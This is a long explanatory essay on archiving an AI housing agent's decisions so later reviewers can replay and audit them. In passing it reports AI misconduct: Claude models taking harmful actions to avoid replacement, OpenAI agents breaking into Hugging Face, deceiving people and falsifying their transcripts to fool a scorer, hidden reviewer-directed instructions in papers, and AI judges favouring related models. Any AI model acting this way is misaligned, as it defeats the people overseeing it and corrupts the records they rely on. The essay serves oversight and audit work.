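A model's reasoning text from 2035 may be hard to read in 2050 because it may not be plain English. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model it had trained mainly by rewarding correct answers, produced reasoning that was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek then rewarded a successor, R1, for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced R1's performance. In tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research the same year, OpenAI's o3 used familiar words such as "vantage" and "disclaim" in its reasoning, in senses that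 readers could only guess at.

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) compared 14 reasoning models. Many wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, especially on harder questions, and then gave a readable answer. Claude models were an exception. When Jose had a model answer using only the legible passages, its accuracy fell by about half, so the illegible passages apparently helped. But when a model attempted the same question many times, its less legible attempts were no more accurate than its more legible ones.

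These results show that training can make reasoning text harder to read, but not that the text gets steadily worse from one generation to the next. The agency could check its own agent by having two people separately paraphrase a sample of the agent's reasoning each month. If their versions often disagree, the text is already too unclear to serve as a reliable record. The agency could then ask the model for a plain version and store it, labelled as such, next to the original.

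### The standards of 2035

The allocation rules are only part of the evidence about the standards of 2035. Courts may have read the rules more generously than the agency did, and many people may have thought the rules unfair. So the archive also needs court decisions on similar refusals, the agency's published promises to applicants, and complaints with the agency's replies.

The record also needs to include disagreements about the rules. Suppose a tenants' association wrote to an agency in 2034 that its arrears rule punished people for debts they had since repaid, and two of the agency's nine board members voted against the rule. If only the rule survives, a reviewer in 2050 may assume that everybody accepted it. A reviewer who finds the rule cruel might then excuse the agency, believing that nobody knew any better, although at least two board members did.

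An agency that chooses this material by itself will probably pick documents that make it look good. The tenants' association and the courts should be able to add their own documents, and the agency should anchor everything in the same year so that nobody can add a backdated protest or promise later.

A reviewer may reach a different verdict by the standards of the time than by today's. Suppose parliament decides in 2045 that landlords must ignore debts more than two years old. By the standards of 2050, the agency would have been wrong in 2035 to refuse even an applicant who really had owed 1,900 since 2032, although the standards of 2035 allowed it. The older standard matters more for whether the agency broke its duty and owes compensation, and the newer one for whether a refusal from 2035 should still count against anybody. If a reviewer gives a single verdict without naming the standard,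 readers can't use it for either purpose.

A reviewer can apply the old standards and still use facts discovered later. The applicant in case 0412 owed nothing, so the refusal broke the rules of 2035, although nobody at the agency knew it. Blame depends on what someone could have known at the time. Here the agent had both the application form and the database's reply, which gave different dates of birth.

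An agency can fail by its own standards, so judging it by past standards can still find fault, though some people object that this excuses too much. If the agency promised in 2035 to decide each application on the applicant's own circumstances, it broke that promise when it refused her over a stranger's debts. Where people in 2035 disagreed, as they did about repaid debts, the most accurate finding may be that a refusal was lawful but contested.

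### Testing what outsiders can reconstruct

An agency can measure whether its archive contains enough context by having people try to reconstruct an autonomous agent's work from it, as a Mondaq commentary for company lawyers suggests companies do with their own records. The agency should give the archived package to outsiders who have never worked there and can't phone anyone who has, because its own staff would fill gaps from memory without noticing.

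1. In 2036, draw 40 cases at random from the previous year, and add some with known mistakes.
2. Ask officials who remember how the office worked to answer fixed questions about each case. Did the decision follow the rules? If not, who made the mistake? Seal their answers.
3. Give the outsiders the package and the same questions, and let them answer "can't tell".
4. Compare the answers, and count "can't tell" separately from wrong answers.
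5. Repeat the test with other readers, leaving out one piece of context each time.

The results for 40 cases might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Package | Correct | "Can't tell" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Without the agent's instructions | 24 | 15 | 1 |
| Without the database documentation | 24 | 3 | 13 |

Readers of the last two packages gave the same number of correct answers, but losing the database documentation is more dangerous than losing the instructions. Readers without the documentation trusted dates they had misread and confidently reached false conclusions, while those without the instructions mostly knew that something was missing.

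With only 40 cases, a score of 36 is compatible with a true success rate from about 76 to 97 per cent. That is precise enough to find large gaps, which the agency can fill while the officials who know the answers still work there. The officials can also be wrong, so where the outsiders disagree with the sealed answers, somebody should review the case before counting an error.

The test is easier than the reviewer's task because readers in 2036 still know the currency, housing market and office slang of 2035. Using readers from another country would make it harder. The agency could also repeat the test every five years with the same questions and sealed answers. In 2045, some of the readers will be people who were children in 2035, and anything they can't work out is likely to puzzle the reviewer five years later.

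## Re-running past decisions from archived models

The record of case 0412 contains only one application and one answer. To find out whether the agent would have refused the same applicant from another postcode, someone has to run the 2035 model again. Running an archived model on recorded inputs to check or probe a past decision is called replay, and it has four uses.

| Use | What the reviewer does | What it can show | Match needed with the 2035 setup |
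|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | Runs the model on the recorded inputs and compares the outputs | Whether the recorded setup produces the recorded text | Every bit |
| Plausibility check | Tests each recorded token against the model's own probabilities | Whether this model could well have written the text | Same model and settings, apart from small rounding differences |
| Counterfactual test | Changes one input and runs the model many times | Whether that input affects the decision | The same, plus answers to any new tool calls |
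| Internal examination | Studies the model's activations with the tools of 2050 | What the model represented while it decided | The same as for a plausibility check |

### What the archive has to keep

All four uses need more than the weights. The archive also has to keep:

- the tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens (with a different one, the model would receive gibberish);
- the code that runs the model, with every library it relies on;
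- the numerical settings, such as how many bytes the software uses for each number;
- the random choices, which means the sampling method and the seed, the number that starts the random number generator;
- the agent's instructions, including any text the software adds by itself;
- every tool response and retrieved document, word for word.

Text that the software adds to a prompt is easy to overlook. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into the prompt. When the tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone led to different outputs on up to 37.6 per cent of problems. A reviewer in 2050 who doesn't know about such a template would re-run a 2035 decision with the 2050 date in the prompt.

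The archived setup must also be the one that handled the case. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two incidents in which the official model might not have matched what users were served. Some companies served the open model Kimi K2 with tool calls only 61 to 72 per cent similar to those of a reference version. At Anthropic, a bug that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen went unnoticed for weeks, and Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. If the agency's supplier had such a bug in March 2035 and archived only the official weights and the corrected code, the reviewer would be testing a different system from the one that decided the case.

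Keeping a record's files in order also helps. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) gave an AI auditor 44 records of agents that develop trading strategies. When the files were sorted by stage and linked to one another, the auditor found all the evidence it was asked for, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. It found 43.2 per cent of the evidence when the same files were unsorted and 27.6 per cent when it had only the final files, and no decision could be replayed in either case. The auditor had a fixed number of lookups, so a person willing to make more might do better with unsorted files. The replay also reused a saved AI proposal instead of running the model again, which is easier than the reviewer's task.

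### Two terabytes and a machine to run them

The weights are the easy part to store. A model with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) at one byte each takes up 2 terabytes, a twentieth of the capacity of the largest LTO-10 tape. Prepaying for 30 years of storage, with the money earning 2 per cent interest, would cost $83 a terabyte if storage costs fall as in the earlier example and $228 if they stay flat. Three copies, or 6 terabytes, would therefore cost about $500 or $1,400 upfront. Even if the agency used 30 versions of the model in fifteen years, one copy of each would fit on two tapes.

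Running the model is harder. Its weights have to fit into the fast memory of GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 15 of them. GPUs from 2035 may no longer work in 2050, and newer ones may not run the old software. Cooper and colleagues had to use exactly the same versions of four layers of software to keep their tests comparable, and each layer works only with certain versions of the others.

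Software could imitate the old chips, but AI chips are difficult to imitate exactly. Nvidia's GPUs multiply large tables of numbers in units called tensor cores, and the company doesn't fully document how these round their results. *Hawkeye* (2026) works out the rounding for particular GPU types and aims to reproduce it bit for bit on ordinary processors. Cooper and colleagues describe this as about ten times slower, which would hardly matter for a single housing case. Researchers need a working chip to compare results with, so they have to work out its rounding before the last one fails.

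A custodian should start each archived model about once a year to check that the software it needs can still be installed. If a software library has disappeared by 2038, its developers may still have a copy. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a LessWrong post, made a similar proposal for the models' own sake. The commenter expected the computing cost to be negligible, but noted that costs would rise if the required software was hard to install.

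### Why the same input gives different outputs

Rounding may make the output differ from the record even if the reviewer has the right weights, software and inputs, and switches off all deliberate randomness so that the model always picks the most likely token.

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A model performs billions of such additions for every token.

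The differences between setups are usually harmless, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model choosing its next word on two setups. On one, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On the other, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Everything the model writes next builds on the word it chose, so the two texts diverge.

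The order of the additions depends partly on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. Karvonen and colleagues report that in 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same input 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, with randomness switched off, and got 80 different outputs. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the lab argues that the main cause is the varying load, rather than parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. It adds that servers without GPUs have the same problem. In a very close case, an applicant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at the time.

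To address this, the lab rewrote the core routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and it published the code. The new routines slow the model's matrix multiplications by about 20 per cent, according to Cooper and colleagues, and they give identical results only on the same type of chip.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware affects a model's answers. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time and three batch sizes. When each number was stored in the usual 2 bytes, more than 90 per cent of one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems were not identical across setups. Using 4 bytes reduced this to 2.2 per cent, but doubles the memory and time the model needs.

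Different text often leads to the same answer. On that set of problems, the model's accuracy varied between setups by a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. It varied by 9 points on a harder competition, but that competition has just 30 problems, so each answer counts for 3.3 points. A reviewer who replays case 0412 may therefore see different reasoning followed by the same refusal. Neither the different reasoning nor the matching refusal proves anything by itself.

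Cooper and colleagues compared three types of Nvidia GPU. The models' text differed between at least two of the types on 31 to 100 per cent of problems, depending on the model and the test. The researchers then rewrote most of the models' arithmetic to avoid tensor cores, follow a published standard for rounding and always add numbers in the same order. After that, the text differed on only one problem, in one of the twelve combinations of model and test, and the final answer to that problem was still the same.

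This approach is promising for archives because a chip built in 2050 could follow the same published standard. So far the researchers have tested it only on single Nvidia GPUs with small models. Greater precision alone would not have been enough, because at about 1 per cent of positions the most likely token was at most about a tenth more likely than the runner-up, and each tenfold gain in precision made flips between the top two tokens only ten times rarer.

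### The price of exact repetition

By 2026 the two most widely used open programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, offered a deterministic mode, meant to give the same output every time. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one of eleven requests in a batch needed deterministic output, all eleven had to use the slower routines, and the server's throughput fell by 56 per cent. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings.

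The slowdown from making models deterministic is shrinking quickly. Xin and colleagues' own method takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings, because it keeps the fast routines and fixes only the few values that vary with the batch. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape and reports 15 to 324 per cent more output than the usual deterministic approach. The inventors of each method measured it themselves, so independent tests may show smaller gains.

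Modes labelled "deterministic" also need checking. *Vosti* (2026) varied the batch size, how the server split long inputs and whether it reused stored results, and found mismatches in both programs' deterministic modes.

An agency that decides 40 applications a day could tolerate even a tenfold slowdown from deterministic mode. But the agency probably shares a server with other customers, and its provider may not want to slow them all down. The agency also has to turn the mode on when it makes the original decision in 2035. If that run depended on the server's load, a deterministic replay in 2050 will give the same answer every time, but that answer may not match the one on record.

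### Checking the record token by token

The reviewer can avoid this problem by feeding the recorded text back into the model instead of having it generate new text. Karvonen and colleagues do this and check whether each token is one the model would have produced.

1. Give the archived model the whole conversation at once, including what the agent wrote.
2. At each position, read the model's scores for the possible next tokens, given the recorded text up to that point.
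3. Recreate the random numbers from the recorded seed. A common sampling method adds one to each token's score and picks the highest total.
4. Subtract the recorded token's total from the highest total. If the recorded token won, the gap is zero.
5. Average the gaps, capping extreme values, and compare the result with gaps from honest runs on different hardware.

Suppose the agent's recorded decision is "refuse". These invented numbers show one position:

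| Token | Score in 2035 | Random number | Total in 2035 | Score in 2050 | Total in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 1.97 | 2.07 |
| refer | 1.50 | 0.55 | 2.05 | 1.53 | 2.08 |
| accept | −2.00 | 0.30 | −1.70 | −2.01 | −1.71 |

On the reviewer's machine, "refer" scores highest, so an exact repetition would have failed and produced different text from this point on. The token check measures a gap of only 0.01 between "refer" and the recorded word "refuse", which rounding can easily explain. It then keeps "refuse" in place and moves to the next position, so the difference doesn't affect later words. If someone had replaced "refuse" with "accept", the gap would be 3.79, far too large for rounding to explain.

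Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of up to 30 billion parameters and found that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly with a shared seed. They also measured how well the gaps separated honest setups from altered ones when at most 1 per cent of honest batches raised a false alarm.

| Difference from the claimed setup | Tokens needed for near-perfect detection |
|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | About 300 |
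| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 |
| Attention cache compressed to 8 bits a number | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Slightly more random sampling (temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0) | A few thousand |

The last difference was hard to detect in the largest model when the honest runs came from several types of GPU, although combining the gaps differently helped. The reviewer in 2050 will almost certainly use different hardware from the original, so the check should detect a substituted model but may miss a small change in the model's settings.

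The check is also better at testing a whole setup than at testing a single sentence. If the official in 2041 changes only the date in the agent's query, he alters a few tokens among thousands, and the average gap barely changes. The reviewer can look at the largest gaps instead, but the correct date may also have been a likely choice for the model, so its gap may be small. The anchored hash is a much more reliable way to detect the change.

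If nobody recorded the seed, the reviewer can still measure how improbable the text is for the model overall. However, detecting some changes, such as compressed weights, then takes roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens as it would with the seed. A cheat can also defeat this test by adjusting the randomness of a cheaper model until the average looks right. Storing the seed takes only a few bytes, so there is no good reason to leave it out. The agency shouldn't choose the seed, because it could try different ones until the agent gave the answer it wanted. Deriving the seed from the case number and a random number published by an outside body would prevent this.

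#### Fingerprints from inside the model

A provider can also store a small fingerprint of the model's activations when the model makes the decision. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer after every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The fingerprints take up about 8 bytes a token, twice as much space as the text. For the housing agency, fingerprinting whole conversations would take about 1.6 gigabytes a year.

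In their tests, Ong and colleagues had no false alarms and missed no substitutions of the model, the prompt or the number format. A fingerprint failed if more than 38 of its 128 values differed clearly in size from the recomputed ones. Runs with nothing substituted had at most 28 such differences, even on different hardware and software, while runs with an altered prompt had at least 67. However, the researchers chose the limits after seeing the errors in some of these same tests, so the perfect score is probably optimistic. They expect small edits to a prompt or slight retraining of a model to be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues found that one fixed limit for all models fails to detect small changes such as compressed weights. Their own fingerprints identified weights compressed to 4 bits from just two tokens.

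Fingerprints show that the activations match the text, but not that the model generated the text. A forger with the archived model could write a false record, run it through the model and obtain matching fingerprints. Fingerprints are therefore useful evidence only if the agency anchored them in 2035, and even then only alongside the token check.

Checking text takes much less time than writing it, because the model can process existing text in one pass. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used Ong and colleagues' method while training a model with the help of strangers' computers, and reports checks up to 100 times faster than the original work. The contributors didn't know which outputs would be checked, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them. An agency could run similar random checks on its supplier in the 2030s, while there is still time to correct a fault.

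Zero-knowledge proofs could replace these statistical tests, because they let a provider show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the model's weights. But at the speed of one 2024 system, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days, and checking the proof would take another 18.

### Changing one input

To test for discrimination, the reviewer can change only the postcode in case 0412. One run of each version isn't enough, because the decisions might differ by chance. Suppose the agent refuses in 190 of 200 runs with the original postcode and in 150 of 200 with a postcode from a richer district. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points is strong evidence that the postcode affects the decision.

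The tools have to return the same results as in 2035. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that running an agent against a frozen tool response tests something different from running it against changed data. The screening database, if it still exists in 2050, would return the debts of 2050. The postcode isn't part of the agent's query to the database, so the reviewer can use the stored reply.

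A changed input may also lead the agent to make a tool call it didn't make in 2035, such as looking up vacancies in the new district. The archive won't contain a reply to that call. The reviewer can invent a plausible one and label it as invented, or count the run as unresolved. Sometimes the call itself answers the reviewer's question, and no reply is needed. To find out why the agent swapped the day and month, for example, the reviewer could change the date of birth from 3 May to 13 May. If the agent then writes the query correctly in every run, ambiguous dates probably caused the mistake.

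The result also depends on what the reviewer compares. *Replayable Financial Agents* compared the decisions, the tools used and the order of their use across repeated runs of two invented financial workflows. The same runs could look more consistent on one of these measures than on another. The housing agent, for example, might refuse in two runs but open the landlord's reference in only one.

A difference between postcodes isn't automatically discrimination, since the allocation rules might have favoured people who already lived nearby. The agent might also have reacted to a conflict between the new postcode and another part of the form, such as the landlord's address. The invented result above also wouldn't show that the postcode was the reason this applicant didn't get the flat. The agent refused three times out of four even with the better postcode, mostly because of somebody else's debts.

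### Looking inside the model

The reviewer can recompute the activations from the recorded text and look for signs that the model had detected the conflicting dates of birth, even though the agent's reasoning text never mentioned them. To learn whether this influenced the refusal, the reviewer would then have to alter those activations and see whether the decision changed.

Such tools often have to be trained on the particular model. Training Google's *Gemma Scope* tools took about 40 times as much text as the housing agency produces in a year. The archive therefore needs a way to run the old model efficiently on new hardware, since a preserved old machine that can barely process one case wouldn't be enough.

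### Promises to keep old models

The housing agency probably won't have the weights of its agent's model. It can store a copy if the developer published them. Otherwise, re-running past decisions depends on the developer preserving the weights and letting somebody use them.

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz called these steps better than anything he had seen from other AI developers at the time, and asked for practical ways to keep old models accessible.

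Anthropic gives four reasons for keeping retired models, none of which is that someone might need to review a past decision. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and making retirement less final might make this less likely. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. The fourth reason, which the company describes as the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic also promises to interview each model before retirement and keep the transcript, but it doesn't promise to act on the model's wishes.

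Anthropic promises to keep model weights for at least as long as the company exists, so if it closed in 2044, the promise would end six years before a reviewer needed the weights in 2050. The promise doesn't cover internal models with little use. Anthropic says it wants to be able to make old models available again, but it doesn't specifically promise to preserve the software that runs them or to give courts or outside reviewers access.

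Keeping a model in service is a separate decision from archiving it. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but left it available to paying users and, on request, to developers. The company has not promised this for other models, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

An agency that buys an AI agent in 2035 should therefore put its own terms in the contract. These could require the supplier to deposit the weights and working software with an independent custodian, who could release them for reviews even after the supplier closes. The entry for case 0412 already contains a hash of the weights, so the reviewer can check that the custodian has loaded the right model.

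### Theft, cost and the limits of repetition

Anyone who steals stored weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or retrain it to ignore them. A thief could copy 2 terabytes in under half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. An old model may be weak by the standards of 2050, but if it could help someone make a biological weapon, it could still be dangerous then.

Every extra copy protects against loss but gives a thief another target. The custodians can encrypt the weights and split the key, as they do for the case files. Running the reviewer's tests in a secure facility would also be safer than sending the reviewer the model. The facility could release only the results, though the reviewer would then have to trust its staff. Even with these precautions, extra copies of the most dangerous models might be too great a risk, and the developer might reasonably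 refuse to keep more than one.

Cost is a weaker objection. Anthropic's concern is the expense of keeping models publicly available all year, whereas a review might need an old model for only a week. The main expense is paying people to keep the model's software working, and many agencies that use the same model can share that expense.

Reproducing a decision also doesn't explain it. An exact re-run of case 0412 would swap the day and month again, find the same stranger's debts and refuse the same applicant. This would give the reviewer good evidence that the record is genuine, but it wouldn't show why the agent made the mistake or whether the refusal was fair.

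A restarted model has no information about 14 March 2035 beyond the text the reviewer gives it, so any answer it gives about the decision would be a new guess based on the same record. The reviewer can use that guess to decide which input to change next.

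## Using later AI systems to review the archive

A complete housing case runs to about 15,000 words, which takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer can read case 0412 without help, but may also want to know how many other applicants the agent refused because of a stranger's debts. The archive holds 150,000 cases from fifteen years. One person would need about 83 working years to read them all, and a team of ten would need more than eight. In 2050 an AI system will almost certainly do most of the reading, and the reviewer will have to decide how far to trust it.

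### METR's investigation of 1,200 agents

METR faced a similar amount of text in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the incident over six days on OpenAI's premises and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, one person would need more than 70 working years to read them all.

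OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To check what this search had missed, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of these messages concerned the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of the fifteen to an agent in the set. A more thorough search by OpenAI later traced six.

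OpenAI then used a plain text search for the board's address to supply 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. When the investigators repeated their test on the larger collection, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of six more. Many transcripts had gaps, so they estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The broader search caught nearly all of the relevant agents, most of which the earlier search for known signs of trouble had missed.

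OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It went through the whole collection twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people, and rated its findings from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model studied the highest-rated findings and a random sample of the rest, then wrote reports. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The reports came to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from some searches.

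The model made errors that nobody noticed for some time. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception did not reveal that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. A later search for tampering found such entries in 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, but missed several cases the investigators knew about.

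GPT-5.6 Sol was also partly reviewing itself, since about 5 per cent of the agents involved ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted a harmful change to somebody else's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model check the summary, the second copy suggested that the first might have been too harsh. They never caught the model lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

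Even a correct reading of the records by the model would have left some doubts. The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they couldn't rule out that agents had altered some of the records. But they judged that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. One of them half-seriously called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage by the reviewing model this time, but he expects that to change.

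### How much current reviewers find

Tests with known answers better show how often AI reviewers go wrong. In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026), who work for a security company, hid attacks among hundreds of thousands of events in the logs of simulated companies, along with innocent events that looked suspicious. Five designs of AI investigator found 82 to 88 per cent of the clues, such as addresses the attackers had used, but only 61 to 72 per cent of the clues they reported were genuine. Each investigation began with an alert naming a person or device to look at, a starting point that a reviewer searching an archive for unnoticed harm does not have.

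In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on 1,423 real agent runs in which people had marked the first mistake. The best model found the exact step in 26.8 per cent of failed programming runs and 32.3 per cent of failed computer-use runs. When answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct, the best result for programming rose to 48.7 per cent.

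The models seem much better at deciding whether a run went wrong at all, until one counts the correct runs they also flagged. These shares follow from the published precision (the share of flags that are right), recall (the share of failed runs flagged) and numbers of runs:

| Model and task | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, programming | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 32% | 17% |
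| GPT-5.5, computer use | 98% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 92% | 51% |

GPT-5.5 caught nearly every failed computer-use run, largely because it flagged nearly every run. Rahman and colleagues also report that longer runs are harder to judge, but their preprint has a placeholder instead of the evidence within each field.

False alarms are a bigger problem when serious errors are rare. Suppose one in a thousand of the agency's 150,000 cases contains a serious error, and an AI reviewer catches 80 per cent of those while flagging 5 per cent of the sound cases. It would find 120 of the 150 bad cases and raise about 7,500 false alarms. Checking all the flags at an hour each would take one person more than four years.

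Better instructions can help a great deal. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), Mohammadi planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. A model that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34 to 76 per cent of four kinds of fault that didn't affect the reply. It couldn't have detected these faults, because it saw exactly the same text for the clean runs and flagged those just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. The support desk was simple and each fault was in a single step, so a messy archive would be harder to review.

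Training on labelled examples also reduces false alarms. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), where 14.8 per cent of agent runs contained an anomaly, GPT-5.4 caught about 81 per cent of these but flagged 41.6 per cent of all runs. A much smaller model trained for the task caught about as many but flagged only 18.2 per cent of runs.

Errors that involve several parts of a record are harder to find. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that models agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as whether an agent had read a certain file, but struggled to follow its actions through a whole log. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reported that models took long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence that an agent had finished its task, even when it had changed nothing.

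A reviewer can also notice a problem and have no way to report it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food orders. Its automated quality check passed 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. The checking model often described such defects in its notes, but its form offered only three categories. The model filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations or shopping carts under "brand voice", and nothing connected the form to the final verdict. The researchers work for a company and studied one product, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

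The housing reviewer's instructions should therefore list the comparisons to make, such as the application form against the database query, and allow reports of problems that fit no category.

### Experience from law and diplomacy

Searchers can overestimate how much they have found. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron studied keyword searches of about 40,000 documents in a lawsuit over a train accident. The legal team believed it had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, but it had found about 20 per cent.

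Later software did better, and sometimes outperformed people reading everything. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack reported in 2011 that people who worked with learning software or carefully refined rules found about 77 per cent of relevant documents on average, while reading only about 2 per cent of all the documents. Ordinary manual review found 59 per cent. The comparison used two of the strongest software teams, one of them Cormack's own, so it doesn't show what a typical team would achieve.

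In 2022 and 2023, the US State Department tested a model on diplomatic cables that were due for declassification. The department trained the model on staff decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then used it to review those from 1997. It reported that the model agreed with human reviewers at least 97 per cent of the time.

Such a figure is weak evidence of how well a model handles rare cases. If only 2 per cent of cables had to stay secret, a model that released all of them would agree with people 98 per cent of the time. A department can also train its model on recent decisions about the same type of document, while the housing reviewer is looking for mistakes that nobody has labelled yet.

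### Favouring related models

Several experiments suggest that models rate outputs from similar models too highly. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models rated their own summaries above those of other models and people, even where human judges saw no difference in quality. This preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judge models also gave higher scores to other models that tended to make the same mistakes as they did.

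METR's experience fits this pattern but doesn't confirm it. GPT-5.6 Sol might have been just as charitable to another company's agents because it had read their reasoning. An investigator could test this by giving the same transcripts to an unrelated model and by removing the reasoning text from some of them.

In the housing case, a reviewer descended from the 2035 agent might readily accept a database match on name and year of birth, repeating the old agent's misjudgement even without any loyalty to it.

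### Instructions in old records

An archive that keeps every document word for word also keeps any sentence that somebody wrote to influence an AI. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to judge them favourably. A landlord's reference from 2035 could contain similar instructions, and the reference would still have a valid hash and timestamp.

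Agents may also write for an automated reader. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's collection showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. An agent writing in 2035 can't test its text on a model from 2050, but a plain request for leniency might still influence that model.

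The reviewing model should have no power to delete records, send messages or change its own instructions. Before it begins, a separate program can search the records for passages addressed to an AI reader. If the program finds one in a case, the reviewer can judge one copy of the case with the passage and one without it. If the verdicts differ, the passage had an effect. The original record stays in the archive as evidence.

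### Training on a past that AI helped to write

By 2050, the reviewing model may have been trained on fifteen years of text written by earlier systems, including letters, news and official reports. If thousands of agents justified refusals in the same way, the model may treat that reasoning as normal.

Old AI transcripts have already affected a newer model. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted like the AI in a fictional scenario from the company's experiments. Anthropic traced this behavior to transcripts of those experiments that had ended up in the model's training data.

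One model can also pass a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told one model to be obsessed with a certain animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model sometimes acquired the obsession. The transfer worked when both models came from the same base model, but generally failed when they came from different ones.

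Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a way of retraining a model with less computing power by adjusting only a small set of added numbers. Outsiders can't easily check this explanation in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its retraining service works.

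These experiments involved training, so a reviewer wouldn't pick up a trait in this way just by reading case 0412. It would be riskier for the agency to train its reviewer on the old agent's records to reduce false alarms. Training a model from another lineage on human-labelled examples would be safer.

### Testing the reviewer

The custodians can measure how often the reviewer misses errors by planting known ones. They might copy 100 sound records, introduce an error into each copy, and mix the altered copies with the originals. If the reviewer flags 80 of the altered copies and 10 of the originals, it can often tell them apart. That result is compatible with a true detection rate of about 71 to 87 per cent.

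When a reviewer is tested on records with planted errors, it mustn't have access to the hashes from 2035, because it could find the altered records by checking which ones don't match. Cases that the agency has already admitted getting wrong avoid this problem, since their records are unaltered. But they are probably easier to find than the unknown ones, because somebody has already noticed them. A high score for finding swapped dates is little evidence that the reviewer can find discrimination.

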